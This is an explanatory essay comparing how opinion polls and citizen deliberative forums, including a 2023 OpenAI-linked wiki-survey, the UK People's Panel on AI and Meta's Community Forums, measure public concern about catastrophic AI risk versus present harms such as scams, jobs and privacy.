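# How ordinary citizens in deliberative forums weigh catastrophic AI risk against present harms

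## What a deliberative forum measures and what an opinion poll measures

A deliberative forum brings citizens together to learn about an issue and discuss it before they give their views. An opinion poll records the views people already hold. Since 2023, AI companies, universities, charities and governments have used several kinds of forum to ask citizens what to do about artificial intelligence, while pollsters have tracked how worried the public is.

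Opinion polls and deliberative forums do not obviously agree about AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Reports from forums seldom emphasize this threat, and most recommend oversight, transparency and help for workers. In November 2025, for example, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were open to risky uses in medicine and finance if they got privacy safeguards and could approve an action before the agent completed it.

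People may worry less about extinction once they have learned about AI. Or the two methods may measure different things, in which case the forum reports and the polls may not conflict. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how each method produces its results.

### Where catastrophe ends and present harm begins

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Present harms are those already occurring or expected soon, such as misinformation, fraud, job loss, bias and invasion of privacy.

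Many cases fall between catastrophic risk and present harm. A terrorist who builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help could cause mass death without any machine escaping human control. A large cyberattack on a power grid might disrupt business for a few days or, in a bad winter, kill thousands of people. Mass unemployment grows out of a harm that people already fear, and it could reshape a society without killing anyone directly. The definitions classify such cases by outcome, regardless of cause. The weapon therefore counts as a catastrophic risk, and the cyberattack does only if it kills on a mass scale. Unemployment counts as a present harm, however severe, unless it ends in a permanent loss of human control. That line is somewhat arbitrary, and survey respondents have no reason to draw it in the same place.

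Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Harm by humans using AI includes engineered pandemics as well as scams, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about catastrophe. It shows which culprit they fear more, but very little about the size of the disaster they have in mind.

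### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. His laboratory's complaint about conventional polls, in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, is that they capture "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". Most people have little reason to study a policy that their single voice will not change, a condition that social scientists call rational ignorance. (The laboratory runs these events and collects fees for the trademark, so it is not a neutral judge of the alternative.)

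Organisers begin by recruiting a sample that mirrors the population and surveying it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full figures for this stage of a 2023 deliberative poll on chatbots, one of a series that Meta sponsors under the name Community Forum. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third of them, 5,476, said they were interested in joining a discussion. The researchers invited 3,974 of these and set aside the other 1,502 as a control group to answer the surveys without deliberating. In the end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

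Participants then get a briefing, vetted for balance by outside advisers, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups. Many recent events use Stanford's video platform, which *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes in a study of a 2021 American forum on climate policy. The platform puts about ten people in each group, manages the queue to speak, limits each turn to 45 seconds and nudges anyone who has kept quiet. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session for all the groups. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate, usually over a weekend. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

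Advocates say the result of a deliberative forum shows what the whole public would think if everyone could deliberate under good conditions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* states the claim in these terms and addresses the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection that when deliberation changes many minds, people outside the room may disagree with the outcome and feel unrepresented. The objection has some force. In the climate forum, the 962 participants shifted significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, so their views no longer matched the public's. A politician who wants to know how voters would react tomorrow still needs an ordinary poll.

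Polls and forums can also be skewed by who takes part. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so anyone can join them. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) excludes opt-in polls from a comparison of American attitudes to AI, and cites one in which a fifth of American adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust never happened. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it got 3%. The climate forum also drew on a random panel, but Meta's did not. Chang and colleagues weighted their participants to match each country on traits such as age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who are not.

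### What the control group adds

Opinions drift for reasons that have nothing to do with a forum. A scandal breaks, a new product comes out, or people simply think harder about a question the second time they see it. Researchers therefore subtract the drift in the control group from the change among participants:

**Effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)**

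In an invented example, support for licensing AI developers rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 42% to 45% among controls. Participants move by 15 points and controls by 3, so the effect of deliberation is 12 points. Looking only at the participants would overstate it by a quarter.

Chang and colleagues asked people to rate a proposal that users should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing. In Germany, the control group, which had not deliberated, lowered its average rating by 0.565 points, and the reported effect of deliberation was a rise of 0.451. Because that effect is the participants' change minus the controls' change, the participants' average must also have fallen, by about 0.11. Deliberation "raised" support only in the sense that participants' ratings fell less than the controls' did.

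The researchers tested about three dozen proposals in each country and found statistically significant effects on eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Their loosest threshold was 5%, at which chance alone would produce about two significant effects per country. The Spanish result therefore looks solid, but the American one is weak.

Even a solid effect is the combined result of the briefing, experts and conversation, and a control group that stays at home cannot show which of these caused it. The control group also doesn't rule out differences in who stayed in the study. In the Meta forum, 74% of the controls came back for the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, so the two remaining groups may differ in patience as well as in whether they deliberated.

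### Citizens' assemblies and wiki-surveys

Unlike a poll, a citizens' assembly produces collective recommendations. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, defines an assembly as a broadly representative group, selected by lottery, that learns about a problem and forms these recommendations. Citizens' juries and panels work the same way with fewer people. Organisers usually combine random selection with quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education.

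The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has catalogued hundreds of deliberative forums and divides their work into phases. Members first agree on the values that will guide them and hear from experts and interested parties. Facilitators then help them weigh the evidence and look for common ground. Members draft recommendations in their own words, and the public authority responds to each one with reasons. In its glossary, the OECD describes the aim as "rough consensus", meaning a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least live with. Members may vote as a step towards that consensus or as a fallback if they can't reach it.

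Participants in deliberative polls rate proposals that somebody else has written, whereas assembly members write their own, within the limits of the organisers' question. An assembly's report contains these proposals and the reasoning behind them. However, most assemblies have no control group, and members often aren't asked a fixed set of questions before and after deliberating, so the report shows what they concluded but not how far the evidence changed their views.

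Wiki surveys are a borderline case. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe a website they built that shows respondents two statements and asks which is better. Respondents can vote on as many pairs as they like and add statements for later respondents to see. In their version, a statement's score is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen statement. Because the score is relative, a statement can do well just because the others are weak.

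Wiki surveys involve very little deliberation. In an OECD study of deliberative processes, Chwalisz required deliberation to include careful weighing of options, which takes accurate information and diverse perspectives. Wiki-survey respondents get no briefing and talk to nobody. Salganik and Levy even put the results on a separate screen from the voting so that people would not copy the crowd, which is good practice for a survey but nearly the opposite of a discussion.

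A study's label can hide whether its participants deliberated. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) is subtitled "Alignment Assembly Report", but its main evidence comes from a wiki-survey in which 1,000 Americans voted on a pool of 136 statements. The ranking reflects the views of all 1,000, but only six of them took part in a discussion, at a later roundtable with OpenAI.

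### What the sample size permits

The precision of a percentage depends on how many people were asked. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For a 50% result, the margin is about 3 points with 1,000 people, 6 with 250 and 28 with 12, though the formula is only a rough guide for a sample as small as twelve. If six members of a twelve-person panel want a moratorium on powerful AI, the share in the population could be anywhere from about a fifth to about four-fifths. A small panel can supply reasons, objections and proposals that no pollster had thought of, but it is too small to justify a claim that "half of citizens" hold a view.

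Real margins of error are wider than the formula gives, because pollsters have to weight their samples to make up for people who do not answer. In *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, two surveys of 500 Colorado adults in 2026 had margins of 6.0 and 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 from the formula. Fewer than one in eleven of the people contacted responded.

Measuring a change takes even more people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports an October 2025 deliberative poll with 202 participants across the United States and 273 controls. The simple margin of error on a 50% result among the participants is about 7 points. The estimated effect of deliberation combines four such percentages (before and after, for participants and controls), each with its own error. Since the same people answer twice, the sampling variance of each group's change is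 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If r were zero, the margin on the effect would be about 13 points, and the invented 12-point effect above would be indistinguishable from zero. If r were 0.6, the margin would be about 8 points, and the effect would be distinguishable from zero. The same event had 52 participants in Colorado, too few to detect anything but a very large shift.

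### Assent, priority and salience

Even with a perfect sample, it can be unclear what people mean when they say that something concerns them. Suppose a pollster asks a pharmacist whether the risk of human extinction from AI matters, and she says yes. Her answer shows assent, which is agreement with a statement that somebody else has put to her. A month later, a researcher asks her to rank eight concerns about AI, and she puts extinction fifth, behind scams, her son's job, medical errors and fake news. That rank is its priority. She later joins a citizens' panel, where a facilitator opens by asking what worries people about AI. She talks about scam calls to her older customers, and over two days she never raises extinction. Extinction has low salience for her, meaning that it does not come to mind without a prompt.

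She has not contradicted herself, even though a poll would count her in the 73% and her concern might not appear in the panel's recommendations.

Questions about concern mostly measure whether people agree that something is worrying. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival. Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe AI might do so, but the wording supports a weaker claim, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. Respondents also didn't have to weigh extinction against rent, crime, or other worries about AI.

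Measuring priorities requires people to choose between concerns. Salganik and Levy favoured paired choices partly because a respondent cannot like everything equally. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Willingness to act is an imperfect measure of priority, since people may rank a danger high and see nothing they can do about it. But the result suggests that people who agree that extinction is a danger are not easily moved to do more than agree.

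People reveal what is salient to them only when nobody supplies the answers. Salganik and Levy recount an older experiment in which researchers asked people what they valued in a job. Virtually everyone who was offered five options picked one of them, but nearly 60% of those asked without options gave an answer that was not on the list. The same thing can happen in a forum, where participants mostly discuss what the organisers put before them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions for the November 2025 forum as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Such questions give participants little occasion to rank extinction risk at all.

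## 2023: the first public consultations after the extinction warnings

On 30 May 2023, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Within days, pollsters asked Americans about the statement. Two consultations followed in which people could consider such dangers alongside their other concerns about AI: a wiki-survey for OpenAI in June and a citizens' panel held alongside a British government summit in November.

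### Wide agreement, little daily worry

Many Americans were worried before the statement appeared. In early April, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Earlier questions about superhuman intelligence and the proposed pause might have primed people to worry, so a few days later YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens without asking those questions first. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

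The second survey also covered eight other ways the human race might end. YouGov found AI in fifth place, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people readily choose "somewhat concerned". Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also worry that humanity will end, so naming a cause evidently produces concern that some respondents did not have when they answered the general question.

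The think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults on the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June. According to its *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. But 68% said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities also asked them for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated the average answer at 26% and the median at 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said zero. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the average up. In the think tank's April poll, only 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

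The highest figures came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank founded to campaign for policies against catastrophic AI risk, which launched that summer with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 70% agreed with the extinction statement, 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 72% wanted to slow AI development, while 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute was open about wanting to show politicians that voters demand regulation, but it also acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

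Other pollsters found much less support for slowing AI development. In a survey by the firm Public First, listed in a review of American polls of the period by the research group AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. The gap between 33% and 72% is too wide to be sampling error, so it must come from the question wording, the answer options or the choice of respondents. Support for a six-month pause varied less with the wording. In April, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question, one of which included the critics' arguments, and between 57% and 61% supported a pause in each.

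The extinction statement did not make Americans more worried about extinction for long. When YouGov repeated its question on 20 November 2023, 18% of 1,989 adults were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, slightly fewer in total than in April. Far more people were alarmed by deepfakes, with 60% very concerned about misleading video and audio in an August YouGov survey about 15 possible uses of AI. YouGov did not ask people to choose between the two dangers in either survey.

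### The wiki-survey for OpenAI

For two weeks in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to make choices of this kind. The sample matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and participants voted through All Our Ideas, a wiki-survey website built by Salganik and Levy. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", agreeing to attend a roundtable and to consider and answer the findings, but it did not commit to following them.

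In each vote, participants chose between two endings to a sentence that began "I want to make sure" and concerned making AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project wanted results that AI companies could turn into evaluations (tests of how a model behaves), so it seeded the survey with 92 statements about which harms to test for, who is affected, and who should measure and fix the harms. Participants added 44 more that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

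The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 330, so the organisers had missed something in what people wanted to say. The top statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. A call for controls on hate speech, planned violence and harmful answers scored 64, as did a wish for AI to help people and not hurt them. A statement against "subversive" uses of AI scored 63.

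The Project describes its priority score as the ratio of a statement's wins to its losses. That ratio would be 1 for a statement that won as often as it lost, but the published scores run from 20 to 67. The scores make more sense on Salganik and Levy's 0-to-100 scale, where a statement scoring 67 would win about two contests in three.

Such a score doesn't measure how worried people are. If everyone in a town rates scams 10 out of 10 for seriousness, job losses 9 and extinction 8, then scams win every vote and score 100, job losses beat only extinction and score 50, and extinction scores 0. The scores are the same in a second town where everyone rates these dangers 3, 2 and 1. If the first town's survey then adds a fourth statement, about something nobody minds, extinction wins one contest in three and its score rises to 33, even though nobody has changed their mind.

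The Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked them by average score. Four categories concern how to deal with risks, and the other 11 are kinds of risk.

| Rank | Category | What the statements concern | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring of AI systems | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Public knowledge of how AI works, and reasons for its outputs | 5 |
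| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, company accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons, misinformation | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | Agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open source | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Different treatment of different groups | 14 |
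| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright and obedience to the law | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Toxicity, privacy, child safety, human-like behaviour | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who's impacted | Access to AI and unequal effects | 9 |
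| 15 | Non-interference | Heavy-handed regulation | 3 |

(The counts add up to 166, presumably because some statements belong to more than one category.)

The Project concluded from this ranking that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. But governance may just be a popular second choice. If three voters most fear extinction, scams and unemployment respectively, and all put oversight second, oversight beats each of those fears by two votes to one, even though nobody ranks it first. Pairwise voting favours options that most people can accept, and people can accept regulation whether they fear a machine takeover or are tired of scam calls.

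Advanced AI ranked sixth overall and third among the 11 kinds of risk, above diversity and inclusion and above social and economic effects. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people see takeover scenarios as a distraction from jobs and fairness, but it is fairly weak evidence. A category's average depends on how well each statement was worded, and wording seems to have mattered a great deal. Preventing the spread of misinformation ranked 8th of the 136 statements, while preventing the use of AI for disinformation ranked 35th. If such similar statements can rank 27 places apart, a difference of two or three places between categories, one of which had ten statements, may mean very little.

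The Advanced AI category also doesn't contain all of the catastrophic risk in the survey. The Project put biological weapons under misuse, together with scams and misinformation, and put human control of AI systems under oversight, the category that came first. The categories therefore can't show whether a vote for human control came from someone worried about superintelligence or from someone who might just want to get past a customer-service bot and reach a manager.

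In the survey, the statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, below every statement about privacy, copyright or bias. Only two statements scored lower, one saying that AI models should be as free to speak as people are (33) and one calling for an end to regulation (20).

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about the extinction statement for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and 31% disagreed with it. Of these, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Much of the disagreement may stem from the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many objected specifically to that comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some of the same people still wanted AI monitored and used with care.

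The nuclear statement was also badly worded. Anyone who read it as the end of the sentence on the screen would have taken it to mean making sure that AI models *are* dangerous. The second-place statement scored well despite its poor grammar, but its meaning was clear. The nuclear statement's low score shows that people preferred nearly all the alternatives, not that they thought AI was safe. It is compatible with 59% having agreed with the extinction statement earlier that month.

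One participant wanted to go much further than nuclear-style regulation and wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The moderators removed the statement, under criteria they had set in advance, because they could not act on it. They kept the opposite extreme, a call to scrap regulation and "just let it run wild". It finished last, and the Project cites this as evidence that the public rejects a "Wild West". Nobody knows how the public would have voted on giving up AI altogether, though few might have supported it. But letting people reject only one extreme makes them look closer to the other than the survey can establish. The later section on forums and polls returns to the effect of removing options.

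The six people who later met OpenAI staff had volunteered for the roundtable, and the Project had interviewed them to check that they were serious. They talked mostly about over-reliance. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and saw herself falling into "that same trap". Another feared that AI would come to make better decisions than people in everything, and that governments and others would rely on it until, roughly in the participant's words, "we lose control over our life". The Project filed this fear under over-reliance, though it is close to what some researchers mean by a gradual loss of human control. The participant reached it by thinking about everyday dependence instead of a machine revolt.

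Its six recommendations asked for monitoring of AI after release, tests for over-reliance, proof that companies enforce their usage rules, data on how people use AI, better public information and more forums. None called for binding law, even though regulation was the subject of the second-ranked statement, and none dealt with advanced AI, although an appendix suggested testing models for power-seeking behaviour. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it was already doing. It promised no specific change. (The Project also worked with Anthropic that year on a chatbot constitution written with public input.)

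### The People's Panel on AI

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on the most capable "frontier" systems. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society groups published an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported that they objected to the dominance of big technology firms, the exclusion of workers and communities, and a narrow focus on speculative risks over real-world harms. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over AI, was one of the organisations behind the letter, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023).

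Connected by Data also ran the People's Panel on AI. In Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, the Panel's originator recalled proposing a citizens' review of the summit, arguing that if AI will affect everyone, industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only voices in the debate. The organisers therefore had a position on who should be heard and, as their open letter showed, on which risks deserved attention. They put the Panel together in six weeks, with money from the Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge programmes, and attached it to the AI Fringe, a week of public events in London that ran alongside the summit.

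The Sortition Foundation, which organises civic lotteries, wrote to people on an opt-in list, and more than 490 expressed interest. From these it drew 12 people from across England, aged 22 to 70, balanced on characteristics including gender, age, ethnicity and previous experience of AI. Eleven took part. At an introductory video call a week before the summit, the organisers asked which AI issues they were already thinking about. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) lists healthcare, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, employment and safety. The safety questions were how safe AI is and whether it could "get into the wrong hands". Asked for one word for their feelings, members offered "curious" and "potential" but also "frightened" and "trepidation".

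The four days in London began with AI that people already use, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. Davies wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that discussing rules for familiar technologies can guide the regulation of frontier ones. That afternoon members heard Nick Clegg of Meta and a panel on why the country needed a conversation about AI safety, then spent an hour with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation. On the second day they tried generative AI tools and talked to scientists. On the third day they attended sessions on work and on democratic institutions, and watched recordings from the summit's closing plenary. They also questioned four experts from organisations that do not work chiefly on preventing an AI catastrophe: the government's technology department, the philanthropic group Luminate, the research programme Responsible AI UK and the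 Institute for the Future of Work.

At the end of that day, members described a good 2028 in a "postcard from the future". Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) records better healthcare, personalised education, affordable housing, less time looking at screens and a future that "is not frightening" because people have learned about AI. Then, on 3 November, they presented seven recommendations:

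1. A global governing body that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A British system of AI governance with citizens at the heart of decisions and roundtables of specialists to supply evidence.
3. Awareness-raising in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, about opportunities and about risks such as addiction to social media.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to pay for.
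5. A continuing national conversation about AI, for which the Panel itself should stay in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that protects intellectual property but can be opened when things go wrong.

The panel's recommendations cover jobs and social media but not extinction or loss of control. In the first, second and fifth, the panel asks for a larger role for citizens, which was the organisers' own cause. The request may still be sincere, since members may well have concluded from their week of work that citizens can contribute usefully. But it is not surprising from a panel convened to challenge the lack of public voice.

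The members also reviewed the summit and the Fringe, and here they did mention catastrophic risk. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that they were glad the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the summit, recognised the importance of AI safety, and that they liked the comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. They welcomed the attention to jobs, education, elections and the creative industries. They wanted to hear more about AI's current harms, "particularly through social media", and about climate change, the power of technologists, the role of citizens, and "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

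The members therefore raised a catastrophic risk and a present harm together, complaining that they had heard too little about each. Their request for defences against such weapons is also better evidence of their own views than their request for citizen involvement, because it went against the organisers' emphasis. The summit plenary they had watched the day before may have partly influenced it. The request doesn't show that they feared a machine escaping human control, and because the list is unranked and has no vote counts, we can't tell how many of the 11 members cared about such defences or how much.

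Other documents suggest that the organisers saw fears of an AI takeover as something the Panel should outgrow. Connected by Data later wrote that some members had arrived with no knowledge of AI, or with "uninformed 'fears' about 'robots taking over'". A facilitator said that looking past the hype to everyday effects left a number of them less fearful and more positive. That may be true, but the facilitator didn't specify which fears had faded. The programme started with smart speakers and brought in experts on work and responsible innovation, so it gave members better reasons to revise their views on those subjects than on superintelligence.

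The fullest published account of the Panel's views is a chapter that Connected by Data edited for *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report that came out some months later. It covers trust, education, social media, work and regulation. Members wanted laws with real penalties, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" They also drew red lines against AI that widens inequality, discriminates through profiling, abuses personal data or replaces human contact where a human would be better. The chapter has a passage on the harms of social media but omits the request for safety systems against weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere in the report, the industry contributors advised the government to put present-day concerns first, while making some provision for existential risks, which in their view "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence".

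## 2023 to 2026: forums convened by AI companies

On 28 and 29 October 2023, the weekend before the Bletchley summit, Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots in four countries. It has since sponsored one on AI agents and another on AI wearables, such as AI glasses. It also joined five other companies in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran all four forums, and nearly 3,500 people took part. Meta publishes the guiding questions for each.

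| Forum | Date | Countries | Participants | Control group | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
| AI agents | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 | How should AI agents and users interact? How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users? |
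| Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not mentioned in the public summaries | Where do users see the most value in AI agents? How should AI agents be used? |
| AI wearables | November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | Yes, size not stated | Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology? How do you think expectations of privacy evolve as wearables become more ubiquitous? |

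### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Meta chose the four countries, which all have many Meta users. The public invitation, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, listed misuse, worker displacement and human dependency as potential risks. The agenda was narrower, with 38 proposals, none of them about job losses, on how a chatbot should treat its user: whether it should disclose that it is a bot, which sources and perspectives it should draw on, whether it may use past conversations or online activity, how predictable or offensive it may be, whether it may answer questions outside its purpose, how human it should seem, whether it may respond to emotional cues, and what part it may play in romance.

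Although job displacement was missing from the proposals, Chang and colleagues report that participants raised it as a risk, along with privacy violations and misinformation. The invitation had mentioned job displacement, so the concern may have been partly prompted, but people were evidently able to go beyond the proposals. The researchers do not report that anyone brought up extinction. When asked what they wanted to tell technology companies, participants stressed privacy, data security and openness about how companies use data. This is some evidence that catastrophe was not prominent in their minds, though they answered after a weekend of talking about personal data.

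Participants rated proposals on a scale of 0 to 10. In Germany, the largest effect of deliberation was a 1.01-point rise in support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organisations. In Spain, it was a 0.99-point rise in support for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. In Brazil and the United States, it was a fall in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, by 1.15 points in Brazil and 0.60 in the United States.

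Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by between 4 and 5 points in Brazil and Germany. But participants also became more likely to accept one criticism, that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement with it rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues do not compare these general opinions with the control group's. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time around the event (the share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%), so some of the improvement in opinion may come from using chatbots rather than discussing AI.

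### One proposal, from first survey to control group

One proposal would allow a chatbot to draw on past conversations to "offer the best user experience, even if the user is not ...". In the first survey, 43.7% of American participants favoured this, 35.7% opposed it and 10.4% did not know.

Chang and colleagues do not reprint the arguments for and against the proposal that participants then read, so outsiders cannot easily judge their balance. The proposal's wording does suggest an obvious argument in favor, that a chatbot can give better answers if it remembers its user, and an obvious one against, that users cannot object if they don't know it remembers them. In the second survey, after the discussions and expert sessions, support among Americans had fallen to 34.0% and opposition had risen to 51.8%, while only 3.9% still did not know.

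The average ratings show how much of this change the researchers can attribute to the forum:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, before | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Participants, after | 4.02 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| Controls, before | 5.75 | 4.43 | 5.07 | 5.14 |
| Controls, after | 5.85 | 3.98 | 4.85 | 4.77 |
| Effect of deliberation | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |

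Americans in the control group, who had heard no arguments, also turned against the proposal, and their shift was more than a third as large as the participants'. In Germany, the control group's shift was about half as large as the participants', and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The effect was largest in Brazil, but the control group there started 0.67 points above the participants, a significant difference, so the two groups were not well matched on this question. Still, participants in all four countries moved in the same direction, and the effect was significant in three.

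Participants disliked the secrecy. After deliberating, 74.5% of American participants supported the proposal when it said that the user would be informed, and 78.0% supported it when the user could also see and delete the history.

In all three versions, the chatbot used past conversations. The closest option to a refusal was a proposal under another heading that chatbots should prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on user data. Between 57% and 65% of participants in each country supported it after deliberating, but between 58% and 83% also supported using people's online activity to personalise responses, with their permission. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support both, and the ratings do not show whether a given person would prefer a personalised chatbot or one that keeps no data.

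### What Meta did with the results

According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum's results guided features such as notifications that tell users what the AI is doing, informed the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helped a team decide that AI agents should default to a more neutral style. Meta does not say what it would have done without the forum, so the size of the influence is unclear. Its account also omits one of the most popular restrictions, that companies should train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and stay out of romantic relationships. More than 70% of participants in every country supported this.

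Meta's first announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, was less careful. In it, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure matches a gain in knowledge, the rise from 39.5% to 60.0% in the share of Germans who knew what an AI "hallucination" was. Support for the forum's proposals never changed by that much. Broxmeyer also wrote that deliberation had increased agreement with letting chatbots use past conversations as long as people are informed. Among participants, average support for this fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, barely moved in the United States, and rose significantly only in Spain.

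### AI agents in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 forum moved to five countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and its topic changed from chatbots to AI agents. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives the size of the control group and treats the event as five independent deliberations. The countries averaged fewer than 180 participants each, so the simple margin of error on a national result is about 7 percentage points.

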